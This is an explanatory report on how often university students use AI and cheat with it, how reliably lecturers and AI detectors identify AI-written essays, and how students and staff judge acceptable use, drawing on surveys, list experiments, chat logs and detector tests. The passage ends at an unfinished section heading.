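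An invented example shows how ChatGPT use and plagiarism could go together without one causing the other. Suppose a department has 100 unmotivated students, of whom 60 use ChatGPT daily, and 100 motivated ones, of whom 20 do. Unmotivated students plagiarise at a rate of 30% and motivated ones at 5%, whether or not they use ChatGPT. Then 19 of the 80 daily users plagiarise (18 + 1), or 24%, compared with 16 of the other 120 students (12 + 4), or 13%. Daily users plagiarise almost twice as often, although ChatGPT has no effect on plagiarism. The difference disappears among equally motivated students, which is the sort of result the press release refers to.

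The same numbers also fit another explanation. Daily use of ChatGPT may have made many of those students lose interest in their studies, which then led them to plagiarise. In that case ChatGPT would be a cause of plagiarism, and comparing equally motivated students would hide its effect. Controlling for the culture of cheating would hide it too, if students start to see cheating as normal because their friends all use ChatGPT. A survey that measures everything at once can't show which came first. It also can't rule out that students who already intended to plagiarise took up ChatGPT for that purpose.

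The study supports a modest claim, that how often a student uses ChatGPT is a poor predictor of whether that student plagiarises, and that motivation and friends are better ones. This is useful for lecturers inclined to suspect every heavy user. But it doesn't show that using ChatGPT has no effect on plagiarism. To show that, researchers would need something closer to an experiment, such as giving a random half of students free access to a good chatbot and comparing plagiarism in the two halves a year later. Chirikov was more careful about the American figures, saying that nobody knows whether frequent use makes students cheat or whether students prone to cheating use AI more often.

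The study also cannot show that promoting integrity and motivation would work better than a ban, because it compared students with each other, not universities with different policies.

The word "plagiarism" also causes difficulty. Under EHU's own rules, using AI is not plagiarism, so a student who submitted an essay written by ChatGPT could honestly deny having plagiarised. If the questionnaire used the word in its traditional sense, it would have missed some of the misconduct that AI makes easy. And if students played down their plagiarism, the relationship between plagiarism and ChatGPT use could look weaker or stronger than it is, depending on which students hid what.

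### Counting cheats without identifying them

Under-reporting is an old problem in research on cheating, drug use and other things people prefer not to admit. Researchers call the cause social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. Promising anonymity helps if respondents believe the promise.

A list experiment gets around this by collecting answers that can't be used as evidence against any student. Suppose researchers divide 1,000 students at random into two groups of 500. The first group sees four harmless statements, such as "I wear glasses" and "I have a part-time job". The second group sees the same four plus a fifth, "I have submitted work written by AI as my own." Students in both groups report only *how many* of the statements are true for them, not which ones.

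Say that the average answer is 1.90 in the first group and 2.15 in the second. Because chance decided who went into which group, the harmless statements should be true of about the same number of students in both. The rest must come from the fifth statement:

estimated share = 2.15 − 1.90 = 0.25, or 25%

The second group counted 1,075 true statements in total and the first group 950, so about 125 of the 500 students in the second group have submitted AI's work. Nobody can tell which students these are, because a student who answered "2" may have submitted AI's work or may only wear glasses and have a job.

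The method depends on three assumptions. The groups must be similar, which random allocation achieves in a large enough sample. The extra statement must not change how students answer the harmless ones. And students must count the sensitive statement truthfully, which is hardest for those to whom all five statements apply, since answering "5" would reveal that the sensitive one is true of them. Researchers therefore include a harmless statement that is true of hardly anyone.

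This protection makes the estimate less precise, because the harmless statements add random variation that has nothing to do with cheating. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 1, the estimate of 25% has a standard error of about 6 points, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 13% to 37%. Asking all 1,000 students directly would give a standard error of only 1.4 points, but the estimate may be wrong if some students don't answer truthfully.

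*Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (Nguyen and Goto, 2024) reports a survey that used this method with 1,386 students at Thai Nguyen University in Vietnam in May 2023. One group saw four harmless statements, and students said an average of 1.821 applied to them. A second group also saw a statement about having cheated in assignments or tests with ChatGPT, and their average was 2.058. The difference suggests that about 23.7% of students had cheated this way. When the researchers asked the first group directly, only 9.6% said they had.

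A third group saw a statement about *intending* to cheat with ChatGPT in future. The two methods agreed, with 21.6% from the list and 22.5% from the direct question. It's odd that students would hide past cheating but admit that they planned to cheat. The reason may be that a university can punish only past cheating. These students had reason to be careful, since their schools remind them every semester that offenders fail the course and repeat offenders face expulsion, and the survey invitation came through the schools' own systems.

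Newton repeated the list experiment in the UK in August 2024, with six harmless statements and a seventh about using AI to cheat in a university assessment in the last 12 months. The second group's lowest option was "0 or 7", so that a student to whom all seven statements applied could not be identified as having cheated. The list experiment gave an estimate of 21.9% for cheating with AI, while 8.9% of the first group admitted it when asked directly.

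| | Asked directly | List experiment | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, May 2023 | 9.6% | 23.7% | 14 |
| UK, August 2024 | 8.9% | 21.9% | 13 |

In each country, the difference could plausibly be anywhere from close to zero to close to 30 points. But the two studies, of different students in different languages, found almost the same difference. If we treat them as measuring one quantity, the combined difference is about 13 or 14 points, with a plausible range from 4 to 23. It therefore seems very likely that students under-report cheating, though how much is still uncertain.

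These estimates are less reliable for smaller groups. Nguyen and Goto report that about a third of women in the later years of study had cheated with ChatGPT, and that the rate was 43 percentage points lower among new women students. That would put the rate for new women students at roughly minus 10%, which is impossible. The study's comparisons between men and women, or between year groups, are best ignored.

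A more charitable explanation for Newton's result is that some students were unsure whether they had cheated. The direct question offered a third answer, "I used them, but I don't know if it was cheating", which 9.4% of students chose. Together with the 8.9% who said yes, they make up 18.3%, not far from 21.9%. The list experiment had no third option, so these students had to decide whether to count the statement. If most of them counted it, much of the apparent dishonesty in the UK was uncertainty. The students' descriptions of what they did make this believable, because one said it was cheating to have asked AI questions when stuck.

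Newton estimates that between 100,000 and almost 650,000 students in the UK cheat with AI. Newton gets the higher figure by applying the list experiment's result to all 2.94 million students, including the first-years and postgraduates the survey left out. Applying the same percentage to the 1.1 million undergraduates the survey represented gives about 240,000.

Indirect questioning doesn't always produce a high rate. Chirikov and colleagues also used an indirect method, but found a rate of at least 9% among AI users, much lower than the 26% in Newton's list experiment. Chirikov's American students answered several months earlier and attended different universities, which may explain the difference.

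Another kind of indirect question is about other students. For *Underreporting of AI use* (2026), the University of Chicago study, Ling, Kale and Imas asked students about their own AI use and the average student's. They wanted to explain why self-reports of AI use differ by up to 40 points within the same setting. According to the University of Chicago, they reasoned that the two figures should match because the students and their peers are the same population, and that the 30-point difference suggests under-reporting.

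This evidence is much weaker than a list experiment. Asking what percentage of peers use AI, rather than asking about the average student, would still only work if students knew what their peers do. The researchers asked another 98 undergraduates to explain the result. According to The Hechinger Report, they mentioned shame and fear of looking lazy or being expelled, but one thought that a small group of heavy users makes everyone assume most students rely on AI. Students have long overestimated how much their classmates drink, and this isn't usually taken as evidence that they are hiding their own drinking.

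### What conversation logs show

The best check on students' answers is a record of what they did, which Contractor and Reyes (2026) had for *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They brought 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, in the United States, into a computer lab to learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay of about 500 words in 35 minutes. In a random half of the labs, students were allowed to use AI and each had a ChatGPT account that was already logged in. The researchers could then compare what these students said they had used AI for with their ChatGPT conversations.

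| Use of AI | Students who reported it | Students whose logs show it | Reported share of logged use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining concepts | 46% | 56% | 82% |
| Drafting text | 17% | 29% | 59% |
| Editing text | 14% | 23% | 61% |

Students used AI more than they reported, even though it was allowed and nobody could get into trouble. Some of the under-reporting was probably unintentional. Students may have forgotten a quick request, or thought of something as "feedback" that the researchers classified as editing. They under-reported even using AI to explain concepts, which is one of its most respectable uses. But they left out a much larger proportion of the drafting and editing, which suggests that embarrassment also played some part. It probably plays a larger part where AI is forbidden.

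By contrast, *Generative AI in Higher Education*, a survey of students at the same college with 634 responses, gives some reason to trust students' answers. More than 80% said they used AI for academic work, and the uses they reported broadly matched conversation logs from Claude and ChatGPT, so students are unlikely to be giving a completely false picture. But such logs only cover people who use AI, so they can't show whether the students who denied using it were telling the truth. The mix of tasks could also match if everyone under-reported every use by the same proportion.

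### What under-reporting does to the gap

If students use AI more than they say, lecturers are less wrong than they look. The measured gap has two parts:

guess − students' answer = (guess − true use) + (true use − students' answer)

The first part on the right is the lecturers' real mistake and the second is the students' under-reporting. Rearranging gives

true overestimate = measured gap − under-reporting

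Suppose lecturers guess that 60% of a class have had AI write part of an essay, and 30% of the class admit it, a gap of 30 points. If the true figure is 45%, the lecturers overestimated by 15 points. If it is 60%, they were right. If it is 70%, they underestimated by 10 points, even though the survey results would suggest they had overestimated by 30.

Students' true use would have to be 1.8 times what they reported to close the 19-point gap in Coursera's 2024 survey. In the Middlebury logs, true use was 1.2 times reported use for explaining concepts and 1.7 times for drafting. If Coursera's students underreported to the same degree, the lower figure would remove about a quarter of the gap and the higher one nearly all of it. This comparison is rough, because the logs count students in a single lab session, while Coursera asked about shares of study.

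A correction for under-reporting has to cover the same behaviour as the gap it is applied to. The 13 or 14 points from the list experiments apply to the share of students who say they have cheated, so they can't be subtracted from a gap in how often students use AI. They would matter a great deal if we compared the share of students lecturers think are cheating with the share who admit it. If lecturers guessed 25% and 9% of students admitted it, under-reporting could account for most of the 16-point gap.

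The German study by Albers and colleagues is a special case because it paid lecturers for predicting students' *answers*. If lecturers correctly allowed for under-reporting, the measured gap is the true overestimate and needs no correction, but if they ignored the incentive and guessed what students really did, the usual correction applies.

The logs and the list experiments both indicate that students under-report their AI use. So if the November 2026 study relied on ordinary questions to students, the gap it found is best read as an upper limit on how far lecturers overestimate that use. Students might, however, exaggerate their use where AI is fashionable or where a survey prompts them with a long list of tools. In that case the true overestimate would be larger than the measured gap.

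## Where do students and lecturers draw the line on acceptable use?

Marshik, McCracken and colleagues found in *Student and Instructor Perceptions and Uses of Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education* that students and lecturers had similar views on which uses of AI are acceptable in academic work. Both groups tend to accept AI for ideas and for correcting language. They disagree most about drafting, where AI supplies some or all of the wording.

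### From explanations to finished essays

Large surveys rarely ask students and lecturers about the same uses of AI. For example, DeStefano and colleagues asked students at the University of Central Florida (UCF) which uses they considered cheating or plagiarism, but asked faculty only about their course policies.

| Use of AI | UCF students who call it cheating or plagiarism |
|---|---|
| As a study assistant | 17% |
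| Brainstorming | 18% |
| Editing papers | 29% |
| Take-home exams and quizzes | 74% |
| Writing complete papers | 81% |
| In-class exams and quizzes | 84% |

A much smaller study, *Relying on LLMs* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026), did compare the two groups directly. The researchers collected 50 chat logs from 16 computing students, wrote up what the students had done, and asked six computing instructors whether these practices conflicted with their own norms. Having instructors judge real behaviour is better than asking them a vague survey question, but six people from one discipline can't represent lecturers in general.

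**Explaining a concept** is one of the most common uses in HEPI's latest survey and probably the least disputed. Students can use an explanation without putting any of the AI's words in their essay, so there is little question of who wrote it. Yet of the 166 faculty in the UCF survey, 24% prohibited AI entirely. Taken literally, that rules out asking ChatGPT what a standard deviation is, though few of them can have meant it to.

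**Finding sources** is harder to classify, because there is less evidence on what either group thinks of it. The students in Lin's study treated AI as a more efficient search engine and used its summaries of papers as a starting point for their own reading and thinking. The University of Manchester's guidelines encourage this kind of use. A lecturer could still reasonably object in a course that teaches students to search the literature, or when a student cites a paper after reading only an AI summary.

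**Correcting language** with AI bothers a surprising number of students. At UCF, 29% consider editing to be cheating. DeStefano and colleagues cite a survey by Lund and colleagues in which 60% of students did not regard tools such as Grammarly as misconduct; the rest did or weren't sure. Signal49 Research's *Educators Embrace Generative AI But Student Adoption Lags Behind* surveyed 402 educators in Canada in the winter of 2023–24 and found that most approved of students using AI for grammar and translation. It counted educators as approving if they thought students should use AI for a task at least "sometimes" and as disapproving if they answered "rarely", so tolerance may have been even higher.

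Students and lecturers usually accept **outlining** with AI, if their views on brainstorming are a fair guide. But some people who allow it forbid language correction, and others do the reverse. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed one student who lets AI help with outlines but never with the writing, and another, Hannah Elder, who has AI proofread her work. A sample policy in Georgia College's *AI Policies for Student Assignments* permits AI for brainstorming and outlining but forbids it once drafting begins, so it would allow the first student's outlines but not Elder's proofreading. In UG 1 assignments at Yeshiva University, students may use AI only to polish text they have already written, so the proofreading would be allowed but not the outlines.

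Both rules make sense. Georgia College's sample is meant to ensure that students write their own sentences, and Yeshiva's UG 1 that they develop their own ideas. A lecturer who wants to know whether students can construct an argument has more reason to worry about AI help with the outline than with punctuation.

Students disagree with one another about **drafting**. In the survey by Lund and colleagues, 84% said that having ChatGPT write an entire paper was major misconduct, but only 51% said this about AI-generated paragraphs. The amount matters in programming too. *Did Alice Do Wrong?* (Harrington, Zlotnikova and colleagues, 2026) showed computing students scenarios that varied in how much AI-generated code a student used, how well the student understood it and when the student turned to AI. The amount of code most influenced whether they considered the behaviour ethical.

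The amount of AI text a student copies is an imperfect guide to acceptable use, though. A student who copies one paragraph containing the whole argument has left more of the thinking to AI than one who copies three paragraphs of background.

Drafting also produced the clearest conflict between students and instructors in Lin's study. Eleven of the twelve students who supplied logs of writing tasks mainly used AI to generate text, and ten of them generally copied the result with minor edits, such as removing false citations. Some had written or revised the outline first. *It's OK Because* (Kim, Toyama and colleagues, 2026) summarises the outcome as agreement between students and instructors about ideas and revision, but substantial conflict over AI-generated writing.

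Kim's interviews with 20 American undergraduates help explain the conflict. Some students said that text was their own writing if it expressed their beliefs or was in their style, even if AI had produced it. A lecturer who sets an essay to test whether students can turn ideas into clear prose will disagree, because even if the ideas are the student's, the student hasn't done the writing.

Most students say that **submitting a complete paper written by AI** is cheating, but the share who say so depends heavily on how the question is worded. When Oxford University Press surveyed 674 undergraduates in June 2024, only 38% said that using AI to generate content for graded assessments was the same as cheating. "Content" could mean a chart or a single paragraph, so this doesn't contradict the 81% at UCF.

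Only 3% of the 841 lecturers in a parallel Oxford University Press survey said they trusted their students to use AI ethically. The lecturers may have thought that students defined cheating too narrowly, or that students knew what counted as cheating and did it anyway. Explaining the rules would help with the first problem but probably not much with the second.

### What each group thinks AI is for

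Participants in Song's Manchester survey did not find it obvious which uses of AI were appropriate. Students were more positive than staff about the likely gains and thought they had the support and resources they needed to use AI. They mainly used it to improve language and produce text. That includes editing, which both groups mostly accept, and drafting, which they disagree about.

Song's explanation relies on "imagined affordances", the things people believe a technology can be used for. In *New paper*, Carrigan (2026) reproduces a passage in which Song argues that people don't use software for a purpose they haven't imagined. A student who thinks of ChatGPT as a proofreader may never ask it to test her on the reading. A lecturer who thinks of it as a machine for writing essays may hear "I used ChatGPT" as an admission of cheating, when the student meant that it had found some spelling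 mistakes. Song concludes that staff need to understand how students imagine AI and to get better at imagining its uses themselves.

This account of how misunderstandings arise is plausible, but a survey at one university and one point in time can't show how much of the disagreement comes from them. Some lecturers understand exactly how their students use AI and still object to it.

*Comparing student and educator perceptions of generative artificial intelligence* (Kennedy, Benini and colleagues, 2026) uses two institutional surveys at the University of Limerick to compare students' and educators' views on teaching, learning and assessment. Comparisons between surveys are sensitive to method, and Gerard (2026) examines how much the measured views of students and staff vary with the approach. Most research on views of AI uses a single measure.

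The gap between faculty and students in UCF's results may exaggerate their disagreement, because the two groups answered different kinds of question. Faculty chose challenges from a list, and 83% ticked using AI to bypass thinking. Students answered an open question, and about 22% (482 of 2,148) mentioned it. Many of the students who didn't mention it might have ticked it on a list.

UCF did ask both groups to rate AI's impact on learning on the same five-point scale, which makes the difference more convincing. Students averaged 4.0 and faculty 2.8. But when asked whether AI would improve their own work, students averaged only 2.8, below the faculty's 3.4.

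A student and a lecturer could agree that brainstorming with AI isn't cheating and still disagree about whether it's a good idea. If the lecturer bans it because she thinks students learn more by struggling for ideas, the student may feel accused of dishonesty even though her objection is about teaching. Among the UCF faculty who didn't encourage or teach AI use, 39% gave cheating as a reason, and 36% said students should develop foundational skills first.

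### Divisions within each group

Lecturers at the same university can have very different policies. At UCF, 34% of faculty required students to cite or document their AI use, 29% had no formal policy, 24% banned AI and 4% let students use it freely. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *AI policy based on a taxonomy of generative AI use for learning* cites research by Gallant and Rettinger finding that students usually don't agree with each other about what counts as cheating, and neither do faculty.

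Many students have serious doubts about AI. Boillos and Idoiaga-Mondragon (2026), in *Students' negative perceptions of the use of artificial intelligence in academic writing*, asked 314 education students at a public university in Spain to name the first three negative aspects of using AI for academic writing that came to mind, and to explain them. The researchers, who work at EHU, collected the answers between March and June 2024. They used software to group the answers by vocabulary, which gave six classes that they combined into three themes:

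- ethics, including unreliable information and possible harm to grades
- the loss of broader skills, such as creativity and reflection, and a tendency to become passive
- failure to develop academic writing, particularly argument, coherence and authorship

Lecturers commonly raise the same objections, which suggests that students who use AI also see the risks. But the study can't show how worried students are, because they were asked only for drawbacks and had to name three even if they thought AI was wonderful. The stated margin of error of 5% also applies only to a random sample, whereas these students volunteered after seeing the questionnaire online or hearing about it from other people.

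Gao, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *To Use or Not to Use*, found that students held several different views on acceptable AI use. They analysed an existing survey of 156 students, mainly at universities in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia and France, on whether students should use AI in their assignments and whether faculty should use it to grade assignments.

| | Faculty should use AI to grade | Faculty should not |
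|---|---|---|
| **I should use AI in assignments** | 31% | 26% |
| **I should not** | 6% | 37% |

The largest group, 37%, opposed AI use in assignments and in grading. They could still welcome it for other purposes, such as explaining the reading or preparing a seminar.

Views of acceptable use may also depend on the country. In the study by Harrington and colleagues, students in Canada judged nearly all the scenarios more harshly than students in South Korea did, and were more likely to think the scenarios broke the rules, although the universities' policies were functionally identical. The researchers suggest cultural explanations, such as different attitudes to authority and individual work, but differences in teaching or in how each university explained its policy could produce the same result.

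### Should lecturers follow the same rules?

Lecturers use AI too. In *STEM Faculty Perspectives on Generative AI in Higher Education* (2026), science and engineering faculty described using it to prepare courses, clarify assignment instructions, turn audio feedback into short written comments and draft replies to students' emails. They also worried that relying heavily on AI-written messages could damage students' trust.

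Students in Gao's survey were more willing to accept AI in their own assignments (56%) than in faculty grading (37%). Gao and colleagues tested this difference with McNemar's test, which uses only the responses of students who answered the two questions differently. Forty students accepted AI only in their own assignments, and ten accepted it only in faculty grading. If the two uses were equally acceptable to students overall, those fifty should have divided roughly evenly, and a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand surveys.

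The students weren't necessarily applying a double standard, because writing an assignment and grading one are different activities, though self-interest could also explain their views. A fairer test would be to ask about the same activity done by students and by lecturers, for example whether AI may write the comments when students review each other's essays and when a lecturer marks them.

Among the 123 students who gave usable answers, the most common concerns, raised by 37%, were about teaching and learning, such as lecturers thinking less critically or losing touch with their students. Another 21% saw lecturers' AI use as laziness or a failure to do their job. The paper's abstract reports that 79% of students questioned the validity and reliability of AI's answers, but that is 27 of the 34 students who had raised concerns about its quality, or 22% of the 123. In the 2024 Oxford University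 Press survey, only 26% of students said they would be comfortable receiving feedback on their work from AI.

There is a good argument for giving students and lecturers different rules. A student writes an essay partly to learn and partly to show what she can do, and AI can defeat both purposes. A lecturer who uses AI to write practice questions isn't being examined on that skill, and if she checks the questions properly, they may serve her students just as well. Lecturers have always been allowed to use answer books that students may not take into an exam.

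This argument is much weaker for grading and feedback, where students expect the lecturer's own judgement. A lecturer who pastes an essay into a chatbot and returns its comments unread is acting much like a student who submits an essay without reading it. That lecturer would find it hard to explain to students why their work must be their own.

Lecturers and students should probably be equally open about their AI use and equally responsible for the result, though the permitted uses may differ. Many students seem to want this openness. At UCF, 75% thought that a syllabus should cover both how students may use AI and how the professor might use it.

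### Second-language writers and clear rules

In *AI policies are repeating every mistake of plagiarism policies*, an August 2026 opinion article for Times Higher Education, Çelik objects to treating every use of AI as either permitted or cheating. Çelik argues that older plagiarism policies assumed copying was a moral failure, and that for people writing in a second language, AI use is a question of learning. At Middlebury College, *Generative AI in Higher Education* found that using AI for editing was especially common among non-native English speakers, so rules about language correction affect them more than most.

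Suppose a Spanish student at an English university has written a clumsy paragraph. She could ask AI to point out her mistakes, study why each is wrong and then rewrite the paragraph herself. Or she could have AI rewrite it and paste in the result without reading it. She will probably learn far more from the first approach, but a complete ban makes both cheating, and a rule that allows AI for language may permit both. Çelik's objection is strong against both of these simple rules.

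Language correction can also change what a student is saying. If she writes that a drug "may reduce" pain and AI changes this to "reduces", her claim becomes more certain. A fluent writer would probably notice, but a student who needs AI's help with English may not, and she would be held responsible for a claim she never intended to make.

The reply to Çelik is that markers need a clear rule. A marker usually can't tell from an essay whether the student learned anything from AI's corrections, and a disciplinary panel has to decide whether the student broke a rule. It would be unfair to punish someone under a rule whose meaning became clear only at the hearing.

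Kim's interviews support this reply. One student believed the course allowed copying and pasting AI-generated text because the syllabus permitted AI for generating ideas. A rule that allowed any use that helps students learn would be even easier to interpret too loosely, and some of the students already justified extensive AI use by saying they learned more that way. All 20 interviewees had reported using AI for writing at least "sometimes", so students in general may be less likely to reason this way.

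Clear rules don't stop every student from misusing AI. One student told Kim and colleagues that using AI against a teacher's instructions without citing it was "definitely unethical, even though I still do it". The researchers recommend explaining the reasons for a policy as well as stating it. This seems sensible, although their interviews didn't test whether explanations change what students do.

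A rule can be clear without banning all language help. Yeshiva's UG 1 level lets students polish the grammar of text they have already written, which would help the Spanish student in a biology course. In an English language course, where the lecturer may be assessing her grammar, the same help could defeat the purpose of the assignment. Setting such rules task by task therefore makes sense and answers much of Çelik's objection, though even a well-chosen rule can't distinguish students who study the corrections from those who simply accept them.

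Students also need to know the rules. *The New Calculator?* (Tankelevitch, 2025) reports interviews with 26 students and 11 educators at two universities, where the guidelines were unclear and educators gave inconsistent messages. DeStefano and colleagues describe a study of nursing education by Blomquist and colleagues in which 77% of faculty said they addressed AI in their courses, yet a third of students were unsure which uses were permitted and 15% thought AI was prohibited everywhere. A second-language writer who wrongly believes this will give up help she is allowed to use, and she has more to lose from the mistake than a classmate who grew up speaking English.

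## How often is a lecturer's suspicion right?

A lecturer usually suspects that AI wrote an essay because it reads like AI or because an AI detector gave it a high score. Two numbers measure how reliable each of these signs is. The hit rate is the share of AI-written texts that the lecturer or the detector catches. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that they wrongly attribute to AI. Both numbers are needed, because someone who suspected every essay would have a perfect hit rate but also a false positive rate of 100%.

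### Reading an essay for signs of AI

Markers often fail to notice AI-written work. The Star's *Study* (2024) reports that researchers at the University of Reading mixed ChatGPT's answers with students' own in several psychology modules, and that markers missed 94% of the AI answers. These were take-home exams, and the AI answers scored half a grade boundary higher than real students' work on average, according to the University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust*.

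Telling markers to look for AI doesn't reliably help. The Cheat Sheet's *Research* describes a test in which experienced university markers knew that some papers contained AI text but generally could not pick them out. Results for other readers vary widely. In the studies that *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews, 60 trainee teachers judged 49.9% of essays correctly, no better than tossing a coin, while two readers of applications to a physical therapy programme scored 97% and 99%.

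Experience with AI may explain some of the difference. *Beyond Detection* (2026) reports a study in which five people who regularly used AI for writing judged 300 nonfiction articles by majority vote and got only one wrong. Lecturers don't have a panel like this when they mark.

The most useful figures come from Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*. They asked five admissions officers at an American public policy school to judge 100 real application essays, half of them AI-written. Of the essays the officers thought were probably AI's work, 67.8% were. Of those they thought were probably human, 70.4% were. These percentages imply that the officers caught about 71% of the AI essays and wrongly suspected about 33% of the human ones. (The researchers relied on the detector GPTZero to decide which essays were which, so these figures are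 approximate.)

Lecturers have an advantage over admissions officers because they may know the student's earlier work. In *The integrity panic is bigger than the problem*, Anna Borek (2026), a senior director at Turnitin, recommends comparing a flagged essay with the student's usual style and tone, and suggests an open conversation if the suspicion remains. However, the University of Sydney cautions against such comparisons because a student who has improved can look just like one who has cheated. It also warns of confirmation bias, where a marker who already suspects a student sees evidence everywhere.

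### How accurate are AI detectors?

Detectors look for patterns of style that are more common in AI's writing than in people's. GPTZero estimates the probability that a text is human-written, AI-written or mixed, and reports the most likely category. Turnitin instead gives an AI score, which is the proportion of the text it attributes to AI. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) points out that a lecturer who sees "98% AI-generated" may not know whether the figure is a probability or a proportion of the text.

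Researchers can measure how often detectors wrongly flag human writing by testing them on text from before ChatGPT. Isley and colleagues used application essays from 2020 to 2022. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, used paper abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and new abstracts that AI wrote from the same papers. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested three detectors on human passages and on AI text from simple prompts, and the technology site The Decoder reported the results.

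| Test | Human-written texts | Wrongly flagged | AI-written texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isley and colleagues | Application essays | GPTZero 0.1–0.3%, Pangram 0–0.1% | Not measured |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 abstracts | GPTZero 0%, Pangram 0% | GPTZero about 85%, Pangram about 97% |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages from blogs, fiction and science | GPTZero 0%, Pangram 0%, Originality.ai 3.8% | At least 99.3% |

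A detector that makes no errors in 306 texts could still have a true error rate of about 1%. The researchers don't work for the detector companies, but GPTZero gave Isley and colleagues free access to its software, and Karr and colleagues thank Pangram for the use of its detector.

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) also found large differences between tools. Pangram was the only one that kept false positives to 0.5% or less without losing accuracy. GPTZero and Originality.ai had false positive rates of 1% or less on longer texts but did worse on very short ones, according to The Decoder. An open-source detector wrongly flagged up to 78% of human texts, according to BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a University of Chicago research brief.

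Turnitin says its false positive rate is under 1%. It doesn't report AI scores below 20%, and accepts that it will miss some AI text as a result. According to Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026), Lucky Atamhenwan of Central Queensland University, who also founded an AI company, tested Turnitin and found that it flagged none of the fully human essays in a sample of 81.

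Independent tests mostly support the leading detector companies' claims about text written entirely by people. The University of the Basque Country's warning that detectors often flag human writing is fair for some free tools but too harsh for the best commercial ones.

Detectors do much worse when a person and AI have both worked on a text. Karr and colleagues had AI rewrite human abstracts to improve the prose. GPTZero then flagged 38% of the older abstracts and 49% of the recent ones, and Pangram flagged 64% and 80%. These flags were correct in that AI had changed the wording, but the research and the ideas were still the author's. The instructions allowed more than grammar correction, so a student who only has AI correct grammar is probably less likely to be flagged. In Atamhenwan's test, Turnitin often overestimated AI's share of essays that were 15% to 40% AI-written, and consistently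 underestimated it for those that were 70% to 100%.

A flag can therefore correctly identify AI use that isn't misconduct. In assignments that Manchester classes as AI Minimal, students are allowed to use AI to polish their language, and a detector may well flag the result.

### Which writers do detectors wrongly flag more often?

The best-known evidence concerns people writing in a second language. In 2023 Liang and colleagues ran 91 English essays by non-native speakers through seven detectors, which wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of them as AI-written. *Who Wrote This?* describes this result and cautions that it may not apply to current detectors.

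Newer evidence is mixed. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT. False positive rates ran from 0% to 100%, depending on the detector. The study included no manuscripts by native speakers, so it can't show that non-native writers fare worse. It also left out the commercial tools that universities buy. Isley and colleagues did test commercial tools, and found no sign that the tools wrongly flagged international applicants to a competitive master's programme more often than domestic ones. Those applicants probably write better English than many first-year undergraduates, so the result may not hold for weaker writers.

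HEPI's *AI detectors and the fairness gap* says that false positives are worst for students who learned English later. This was clearly true of the detectors of 2023. With the best current detectors, the greater danger to these students is probably being flagged for legitimately using AI to correct their English.

The evidence on autistic writers is weaker. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) compared Reddit posts from autism forums with posts from general forums. Once they had cut the posts to the same length, the detector flagged 1.7% of those from autism forums and 1.2% of the others. The difference was statistically significant, but the detector dates from 2019 and the researchers could only guess who was autistic.

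The subject may matter too. The University of Kentucky suggests that formulaic writing, such as descriptions of standard methods, is more at risk of being flagged. Karr and colleagues found the opposite pattern in abstracts from 2023 to 2025, where Pangram flagged 27% in theology and 2% in chemistry. But neither commercial detector flagged any of the 2013–15 abstracts, including 74 in theology, so theologians may have started using AI more than chemists.

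### Why the same flag can be 96% or 68% reliable

A false positive rate of 2% doesn't mean that 98% of flags are right. That also depends on how many of the essays are AI-written:

share of flags that are right = (hit rate × AI share) ÷ (hit rate × AI share + false positive rate × human share)

Suppose a test catches 80% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. If AI wrote 400 of 1,000 essays, the test catches 320 of them and wrongly flags 12 of the other 600. If AI wrote only 50, the test catches 40 of them and wrongly flags 19 of the other 950.

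| | AI wrote 40% | AI wrote 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Flags that are right | 320 | 40 |
| Flags that are wrong | 12 | 19 |
| All flags | 332 | 59 |
| Share of flags that are right | 96% | 68% |

The test is equally good in both cases, but when fewer essays are AI-written, it makes fewer correct flags and wrongly flags more honest students.

A lecturer who overestimates how common AI writing is will therefore trust a flag too much. If she believes AI wrote 40% of her students' essays and the true figure is 5%, she will think one flag in 28 is wrong, when nearly one in three is wrong.

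Her own reading suffers much more from the same mistake. Suppose she is as good as the admissions officers, catching 71% of AI essays and wrongly suspecting 33% of human ones. If AI wrote 40% of the essays, 59% of her suspicions are right. At 5%, only 10% are. (This assumes that she would be just as suspicious in both cases. A lecturer who expected little AI use might accuse fewer students.)

Nobody knows the true share at most universities. Borek reports that one in ten submissions by Australian students and 19.4% of those by American students were more than 80% AI-written. At those shares, 82% of the invented test's flags would be right for the Australian students and 91% for the American students. But Turnitin sells AI detection, and the figures don't separate forbidden AI use from permitted use.

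Small error rates also add up over a degree. If a student submits 40 essays and each has a 0.2% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is nearly 8%. In practice, errors may cluster in certain students' work, so that fewer students get a false positive but some get several.

### The University of Valencia turns against detectors

In September 2026 the University of Valencia announced that it would ban AI detectors from assessing academic work. Joan Vila, the rector's delegate for AI, said the detectors were "not at all robust" and made errors in both directions, according to Crònica Camp de Túria's *La Universitat de València prohibirà els detectors d’IA* (2026). The headline of Telecinco's *Los nuevos exámenes que llevará a cabo la Universidad de Valencia* (2026) described the false positives as "very high". Telecinco reported false positives for texts Spanish students had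 written in English and for texts in academic language.

The university does not plan to ban AI. Lecturers will decide how students may use it in their subjects, and the university is considering ways for students to declare their use. It wants to rely more on tests that show directly what a student can do, which may mean more oral exams and handwritten papers.

"Very high" doesn't match independent tests of the leading commercial detectors, so the strength of Valencia's case depends on which tools its lecturers used. Other universities have made similar decisions, with Waterloo in Canada dropping Turnitin's AI detection in September 2025 and Curtin in Australia doing the same in January 2026, according to HEPI's *Catching the wrong students*.

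### What does a misconduct hearing need?

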